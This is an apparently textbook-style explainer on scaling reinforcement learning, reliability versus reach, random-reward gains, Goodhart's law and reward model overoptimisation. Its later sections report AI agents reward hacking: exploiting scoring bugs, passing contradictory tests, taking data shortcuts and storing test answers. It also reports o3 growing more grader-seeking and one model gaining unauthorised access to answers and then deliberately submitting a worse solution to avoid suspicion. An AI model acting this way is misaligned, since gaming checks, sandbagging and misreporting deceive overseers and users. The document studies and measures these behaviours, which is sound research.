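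In some environments, the score already follows a regular trend. In CoinRun, where the player either collects a coin or doesn't, the ratio of failures to successes falls as a power of intrinsic performance, with an exponent of 0.40 in easy mode. Halving the ratio therefore takes about 5.7 times as much compute. In two-player games, ratings calculated from wins and losses can also follow a regular trend. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) adapted one such rating, the Elo score, to single-player games. In StarPilot and the survival game Craftax, its scaling laws accurately predicted performance in runs with up to 100 times more compute.

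### Reward curves for language models

For language models, researchers usually plot the share of problems solved. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that an S-shaped curve predicts the rest of a run well from its early part:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is the compute used so far, $R_0$ is the starting reward, and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

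Suppose a run's reward starts at 0.30 and has a ceiling of 0.60, with $B = 1$ and half the gain reached by 2,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). The reward is 0.36 after 500 GPU-hours, 0.45 after 2,000, 0.54 after 8,000 and 0.58 after 32,000. The first two fourfold increases in GPU-hours each add 0.09, but the third adds about 0.04.

Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems and regularly tested it on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results of the next 50,000. The ceiling that the curve approached depended on the training recipe. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeat runs of the final recipe differed by only about 0.02. Some recipes that looked better early had lower ceilings,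 so a fast early rise is a poor reason to choose a recipe.

The same experiments also show that a correct reward can rise without a matching gain elsewhere. When each update used a small batch of problems, scores on outside tests stopped improving while the reward on held-out problems kept rising. Larger batches avoided this. The held-out problems were new to the model, but they resembled the training problems more closely than the outside tests did.

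Other developers report a straight line when they plot scores against the logarithm of compute or training steps. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, describes log-linear gains on mathematics, programming and software repair over many thousands of steps. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, so its score on that test could rise by at most three more percentage points.

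A straight line and an S-curve can be hard to tell apart because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. In the imaginary run, a developer who stopped at 8,000 GPU-hours would have seen two equal gains and might have predicted 0.63 at 32,000, which is above the ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps of two runs, then checked them against the results up to step 350. A model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning.

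### Ord's argument that reinforcement learning scales poorly

A log-linear curve rises steadily, but each equal gain takes several times more compute than the last. In October 2025, Toby Ord argued that this makes reinforcement learning a very inefficient way to use more compute. He used two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised o1's AIME score from about 33% to 66%. Giving the model 100 times more compute to reason when answering raised its score from about 20% to 80%. At the rate for reinforcement learning, going from 20% to 80% would take roughly 10,000 times more training compute.

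Ord then compared this with pretraining. Earlier estimates suggested that 100 times more pretraining compute, about the step from one GPT generation to the next, improved performance as much as 1,000 times more compute for answering. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as answering does, the same improvement requires a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

Early gains still added little to total training compute, because reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of it. Khatri and colleagues put reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 3.75% of pretraining compute. Raising that share from 1% to 10% adds only about 9% to the total. But once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in it multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that xAI's Grok 4 had reached the point where the two were equal, and that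 the other leading companies were close behind.

The inefficiency plausibly arises because pretraining gives a model feedback on every token, whereas a long attempt at a problem may earn only a single reward. The long log-linear runs since then are consistent with Ord's description of the slope of such a line.

The estimate of a million is much less certain than the general point because it combines several rough conversions, and small changes in them greatly change the result. If reinforcement learning needed 1.5 times as many factors of ten instead of twice as many, the estimate would be about 30,000. The charts also describe particular models and methods. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute, so better base models and training recipes can produce the same gain with much less compute.

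Ord also attributes most of the improvement to longer reasoning, which users have to pay for with every answer. The gain in capability is still real, because a base model given 30 times more tokens usually can't make good use of them. Reasoning models learned to do so through reinforcement learning.

Ord concluded that progress from scaling up compute would slow. Overall progress has instead sped up, as measured by METR's time horizons. This is not a clean test of his argument, because pretraining also improved quickly in 2026 and AI companies don't publish how much compute each stage of training used.

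### Reliability and reach

A rising reward curve can mean that a model solves more problems or that it solves the same problems more often. Average return can't separate these, but pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts, can. If a model has probability $p_i$ of solving problem $i$ in one attempt, its expected score on $n$ problems is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

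Suppose one model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time, and another always solves five of them and never solves the other five.

| Attempts per problem | Each problem 10% of the time | Five always, five never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 34% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 50% |

The second model is five times better with one attempt but worse with seven or more. It is the better choice for someone who asks a question once and can't check the answer. The first model is better for a mathematician with a proof checker, who needs only one correct proof in 64 attempts.

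Yue, Chen and colleagues found this kind of crossover in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared open models with versions trained with reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

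The cause was visible in the success rates on individual problems. After training, more problems had success rates near 100%, fewer had rates of 10% or 20%, and more had no successes. Training had moved the models' results from something like the first column of the table towards the second.

Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in mathematics, where wrong reasoning may still lead to the right answer. So Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The crossover also appeared in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

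Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning can achieve. A model trained by distillation, which uses a stronger model's worked solutions, did better than the base model at every number of attempts. But they studied fairly small open models and did not settle whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result.

### Evidence that reach can grow

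In a 2025 project called ProRL, the chip company NVIDIA tried longer training, using a mix of reasoning tasks to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. According to Khatri and colleagues, this uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. NVIDIA also says the training expanded what the model can reason about, though the company had to deal with a plateau in later work.

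Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes in one set of experiments. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on 48,000 maths problems and gave each up to 1,024 attempts at a range of tests. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was the one Yue and colleagues had reported. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of competitive programming problems, whether Qwen's pass@1024 rose or fell depended on whether the researchers added 5,000 coding problems to the mathematics training data.

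Reach can grow like this without the model learning a new method. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1 of 10,000 attempts, which gives it only a 10% chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts. If training makes the successful method ten times as common, that chance rises to 64%. If training makes some other method more common instead, the successful one may practically disappear. Cheng and colleagues prove that pass@k with many attempts depends mainly on problems like this one, where the chance of success per attempt is around one in $k$.

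They also compared the methods Qwen used before and after training, using 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a much faster binary search.

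Sixteen answers are too few to establish that this is a new ability, though it looks like one. A method that the base model uses 2% of the time would be missing from 16 answers in 72% of cases. More samples would help, but they can't show that the base model would never use the method, because a language model normally gives every possible text some tiny probability. Even random typing would produce a proof with enough attempts. Whether reinforcement learning takes a model "beyond" its base model therefore depends on how many attempts count as realistic. If a user can make 100 attempts, and training raises a method's frequency from one in a million to one in ten, the user gains a real capability, even though the base model could have used the method in theory.

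The way researchers mark answers can also change the result. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Xumeng Wen and others, which found that comparisons of reach can change when the reasoning must be correct as well as the final answer.

### Gains from random rewards

The clearest evidence that training can bring out existing ability comes from rewards that contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, and some rewards for wrong answers also raised it.

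A random reward can't teach a model which answers are right, so the ability behind the gain must have come mostly from earlier training. Prompting had a similar effect without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to a side effect of GRPO, which limits how much an update can raise the probability of a token. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.80 can gain up to 0.16, while one with 0.10 can gain only 0.02. Random rewards push in no particular direction on average, but the limit favours whatever the model already does often. Qwen often reasons by writing computer code without running it, and its answers tend to be better when it does. During training with random rewards,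 the share of its answers that used code reasoning rose from 65% to over 90%.

The effect depended on the model family because it requires a useful habit that training can strengthen. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 mostly gained little from the rewards that worked for Qwen, and sometimes got worse. Qwen's switch to code probably doesn't explain all of its gain. Even if the share of answers with code had risen from 65% to 100%, that alone would produce the 21.4-point gain only if those answers were right 61 percentage points more often than answers without code.

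Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8%. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on problems from AIME 2025. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that such training makes Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning, which would mean that part of the ability it brought out was memory.

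The size of the gain is uncertain too. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with official and standardised results and found discrepancies. If researchers test the original model under poor conditions, some of the later gain may come only from learning the expected format. Chandak and colleagues argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original has a few worked examples in its prompt.

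Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both main explanations. They calculated that the clipping effect is too weak to be a useful signal, and found gains from random rewards in some Llama models as well. They suggest that strong models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more carefully selected data. Both learned from exactly the same answers with the same random rewards, so both had the same number of wrong answers to reinforce. With one set of answers, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. With another set, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9. The test problems were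 newly generated arithmetic, so leaked answers can't fully explain the gains.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the maths questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. One OLMo version's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. The instruction alone seems to have prompted a way of working that random updates could then strengthen. However, these high scores come from the best of 32 runs, and a typical run gained much less. Choosing the best run also requires knowing the right answers.

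*Spurious Rewards* recommends training with random rewards as a control. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points on MATH-500 with correct rewards and 21.4 with random ones, so only 7.7 points can be attributed to the rewards being correct. Mao and colleagues also use training to test what a model is ready to learn. Two OLMo versions both scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems before training, but after the same training with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one and 55% for the other.

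## When reward rises and the task is not done

Most rewards, such as test results or a preference model's ratings, are proxies for the outcome people want. As training raises the reward, that outcome may improve, level off or get worse.

### Selecting on a noisy measure

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a remark about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). The usual version of Goodhart's law is now "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It applies to any measure, including loss if legislation were to limit it.

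Goodhart's law is partly a matter of ordinary statistics. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with skill, so the tallest players are usually not the best.

Suppose a model writes many answers to a question, a grader scores them, and a developer keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The winning answer is probably better than average, but its error is probably higher than average too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case:

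$$\text{expected quality} = \text{score}\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

Here the two variances are equal, so on average half of the winner's score is quality and half is error. Quality still improves as the developer samples more answers, but half as fast as the score.

Other kinds of error can make quality fall. Suppose a second grader measures quality exactly, except that 1 answer in 1,000 triggers a fault and scores 10. The answers that trigger the fault have an average quality of 0.

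| Answers sampled | Winner's score, bell-curve errors | Winner's quality, bell-curve errors | Winner's quality, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With the second grader, a sample of 100 answers has a 10% chance of including a faulty score, and a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance. An answer with a faulty score ranks above every good answer in the sample.

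El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. They call Goodhart's law weak when too much optimisation is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. In the last row of the table, selecting with the second grader is useless because the winner is no better than a random answer. Selecting would be harmful if the faulty answers had a quality of −1.

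### Optimising against a learned grader

Measuring this effect with human judges would take a very large number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

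They used two methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. For both, they measured how far the optimised model $\pi$ had moved from the starting model $\pi_{\text{init}}$:

$$d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimised model from the starting model. If it is 6, the optimised model's answers are typically about 400 times less probable under the starting model than under the optimised one. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of 5.9 and a distance $d$ of 2.4.

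The gain in gold score, $R$, followed a different formula for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. Broadly, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the gold score rises and $\beta$ how strongly it bends down. The score peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, this is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning, it is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the gain is $\beta$ times that distance.

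Suppose best-of-n has $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$. The gain peaks at 1.25 at a distance $d$ of 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question, and falls to zero when $d$ is 5. For reinforcement learning with $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gain peaks at 1.48 when $d$ is 7.4. Reinforcement learning generally moves a model much further for the same improvement, so $d$ is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

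Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so developers could optimise against them for longer. A larger language model started with better answers but reached its peak at almost the same distance as a smaller one.

One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy gave its highest score to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it gave its highest score to an answer about a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it stops improving the answers.

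Out of 30,000 answers, the proxy gave its highest score to one about a pothole. The gold model scored that answer 0.55, higher than the sponge answer, so the gold model is an imperfect judge too. The experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model. It doesn't measure any gap between the gold model and what people want.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their simplified model of the problem, the gain in true reward can't exceed

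$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the divergence the developer allows, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the true reward, and $p$ the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. If $\sigma$ is 1 and $p$ is 0.01, 100,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.90, and a million support at most 4.45. Ten times as much data raises the limit by only 14%. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may do damage.

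To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew about as slowly as predicted, even when random noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, a logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The tests used no human judgements and relied on best-of-n and an idealised substitute for reinforcement learning.

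Other researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Combining several reward models, or giving lower scores to uncertain answers, reduces the problem.

### When one reward can safely replace another

Designers would like a proxy that they could optimise without limit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show that this is rarely possible. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, or ways of behaving, that the two rewards rank in opposite orders:

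$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

$J$ is a policy's average return. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. The robot then earns more by cleaning only the attic, which is worth 1, than by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth 2, so the pair of proxy and true reward is hackable. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, provided the robot always cleans the same rooms.

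That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic on 60% of days and does nothing else. Another cleans the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day. The proxy gives the first policy 0.6 and the second 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Average return adds up the reward for each action, weighted by how often the policy takes it. If policies can vary freely, some small change to the policy will always sacrifice a little of what the proxy rewards to gain more of what it leaves out. The only exceptions are when both rewards give the same ranking of policies, or when one gives every policy the same average return. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. The result still holds if the designer considers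 only policies that come close to the maximum proxy return. But for a finite list of policies, such as those that never act at random, there is always a useful and safe proxy that differs from the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts any pair of policies, even ones that training is unlikely to find. A robot that solved climate change while neglecting the dishes would have a low proxy reward and a high true reward, but nobody needs to worry about that case. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of safety, but it doesn't imply that training will go wrong.

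In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose a looser definition. They start with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy is hackable if optimising it fully gives a lower true return than the base policy had. By this standard, hacking on Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve begins at twice the distance of the peak, where the model has lost all the true reward it gained.

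### Agents that pass the test without solving the problem

Language models now find weaknesses in graders without anyone pointing them out. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task. When asked, the models could say that users wouldn't want this. MIRI's overview, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), reproduces some of METR's rates. Models hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt, and in 95% when the prompt asked them to use only methods the designer probably intended.

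*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models pass tests by violating their instructions. It changes the tests in coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written instructions, which models are told to follow. Any pass is therefore a violation, so no one has to judge each case. On repairs to real software, GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks with one altered test and 54% of tasks whose tests contradicted each other. On short programming problems with one altered test, it passed only 2.9%.

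Stricter prompts cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on short problems with contradictory tests, but only from 66% to 54% on the repairs. Giving the model a way to stop and report a faulty task lowered the rate on the repairs further, to 9%.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gives agents data-modelling tasks with an optional shortcut. In one task, agents predict a value for records that come from various sources, such as devices. Each device adds its own fixed amount to the value. The devices in the public test also appear in the training data, so an agent can look these amounts up. The hidden test uses new devices, so the lookup fails and only the general pattern helps.

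AI judges classified 57.1% of runs by seven agents as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. Kimi's rate was low partly because it recorded no experiments in many runs. Half of the prompts asked only for a high public score, so using a shortcut in those runs could count as following instructions. But an explicit warning against such shortcuts lowered the average rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

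*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) covers larger programs, with 30 tasks ranging from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. Each task has a visible test suite that checks features separately and a hidden one that checks whether they work together, as the specification requires. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the hidden scores were often much lower. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap widened by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only a fifth of the variation.

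Zhao and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" too broadly when they apply it to the whole gap. Some agents did store the answers to visible tests, but others wrote features that worked individually and failed in combination, which is an ordinary programming mistake. The gap is still a good measure of how much the visible score overstates the program's quality.

In *ImpossibleBench*, the more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. In *SpecBench*, the weaker models had the larger gaps. The two coding studies probably differ because of their tasks. A model can pass an impossible test only by finding a way around it, which takes skill. *SpecBench* tasks have honest solutions, and stronger models are better at writing them.

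Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the rates may not apply to current systems.

### Three ways to earn the same reward

A model can earn a high reward because it has learned the intended ability, because it exploits the grader, or because it has become competent at pursuing a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training.

The standard example of an agent learning a different goal comes from the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents learned to dodge enemies and reach it. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, agents often ran past it to the end of the level. The grader rewarded exactly what the designers wanted, but throughout training, running to the end had earned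 the same reward as collecting the coin.

More varied training reduces the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an algorithm that learned to go for the coin after practising without reward on levels where the coin had been moved.

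Different held-out tests separate the three cases:

| What the model learned | New problems, same grader | New problems, independent check | New conditions that separate the two goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended ability | High | High | High |
| An exploit in the grader | High | Low | Low |
| A different goal | High | High | Low |

New problems with the same grader reveal memorised answers, but they don't separate these cases. An independent check has to measure the result in a way the exploit can't affect, such as through a hidden test suite or a maintainer's decision on whether to accept the code. In the two regression tasks in *BAITBENCH*, runs classified as hacking typically had prediction errors about 1.0 higher on the hidden test than on the public one. In the other runs, the typical difference was 0.01.

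To detect that an agent has learned a different goal, researchers have to change the conditions, as they did by moving the coin. The way the agent fails also helps show whether it has a different goal or lacks ability. An agent that dodges every enemy and runs past the coin can play the game but is pursuing something else, unlike one that falls to the first enemy because it can't play.

### When the goal is to please the grader

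A model that aims to satisfy the grader can earn full reward in training. If the grader rewards what the developer wants, that model behaves exactly like one that aims to do what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

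The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task that required them to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although breaking the promise would help them finish.

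| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four versions of o3 and 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set any two of the others against each other, the results changed much less between versions, so the later versions weren't simply more responsive to the documents.

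The method also identified models that were known to exploit tests. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to produce a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that cheats by editing its tests. On one style choice, beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86, although the documents never mentioned cheating.

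This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to try to satisfy its grader, but it comes from one training run. The increase was weaker on some coding tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. The method may also stop working if future models recognise the beliefs as planted.

### What an exploit says about ability

Exploiting a grader can take considerable skill. One *SpecBench* agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognised the test inputs and looked up stored answers. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. These models could analyse how a test worked and anticipate what a reviewer would notice, but their scores don't show whether they could have done the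 original task.

Under Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability, an exploit isn't an attempt at the task, so it counts neither for nor against the ability to do it. But an evaluator who needs a single score must decide how to count it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The higher figure is beyond the range METR considers reliable.

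The lower figure may be too low, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks without using a loophole. The higher figure counts exploited loopholes as completed work. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would give a better estimate of the intended ability. Evaluators interested in cybersecurity should also record the exploits, since finding software flaws is one of the abilities they want to measure.

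## From automatic scores to real work

A model can pass every test without cheating and still produce work that nobody can use as it is. A test checks only what its author thought of and could express as a program. People who need a problem solved usually want more than that, and they rarely write all of it down.

### What a test suite leaves out

Software is a good place to study this gap because open-source projects do their work in public. A contributor proposes a change to the code in a pull request. The project's maintainers, who are responsible for its quality, review the change and often ask for revisions before merging it into the main code or rejecting it.

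Sometimes the request is unclear. In one case from METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent had to write a function that applies an operation to every item in a list. The agent's version returned the list afterwards and skipped empty positions, while the maintainer's version did neither. The request didn't specify either behavior, and the tests didn't check for them.

Projects also have unwritten standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked for a single new function to handle every warning in a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same text either way. But if a maintainer later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning would go there. The maintainer who designed the task would not merge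 code like this.

Other mistakes come from not knowing the project. One of METR's tasks was to make a software library recognise alternative names for data types. The agent did this but ignored custom rules that users had set for those names, which the library already supported. The tests caught the mistake only because a maintainer had thought to check for it.

Code changes in real projects often come out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that, as a result, the original request, the final code and the tests don't always match. In a benchmark, the model usually gets only the request and has nobody to ask about it. This can make a model look worse than it would be in a team, where it could revise its work after a review.

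Someone also has to check the work. An automatic grader does this with almost no human effort, but a reviewer has to read the change and understand it.

### One change on its way to being merged

In August 2025, METR compared automatic tests with human review on the same work. It gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent couldn't see the tests.

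One task was to write a function that cuts out part of a text by counting characters as a reader sees them. A computer may store a single family emoji as several joined characters, so ordinary counting gives the wrong result. The agent's function passed all the tests, which covered ten kinds of input, including emoji, Hindi and Chinese.

A METR reviewer then read the whole change. The function worked as well as the maintainer's, but it was longer, included unnecessary checks and didn't use the project's existing function for counting such characters. The change also had too few tests of its own, poor documentation and formatting errors. The reviewer estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems before the project could merge the change.

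The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR reviewed 15 changes, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing changes had too few tests, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that the 15 changes would take an average of 42 minutes to fix, or 26 minutes for those that had passed.

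Whether an agent saves time depends partly on how long its work takes to check. The tasks took people 78 minutes on average. By these rough estimates, if an agent's version takes 42 minutes to fix, then describing the task, waiting for the agent and finding the faults must take less than about 36 minutes in total. METR's reviewers could compare each change with the maintainer's finished version, which a developer at work doesn't have.

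The study was small, and when METR shared the results, Rein advised against taking the exact numbers too seriously. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards.

### What maintainers would merge

METR's next study used real maintainers and a much better-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and it succeeds if the change passes hidden tests.

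METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

METR used this figure to adjust for how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were. If they would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34 divided by 68, or 50%. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

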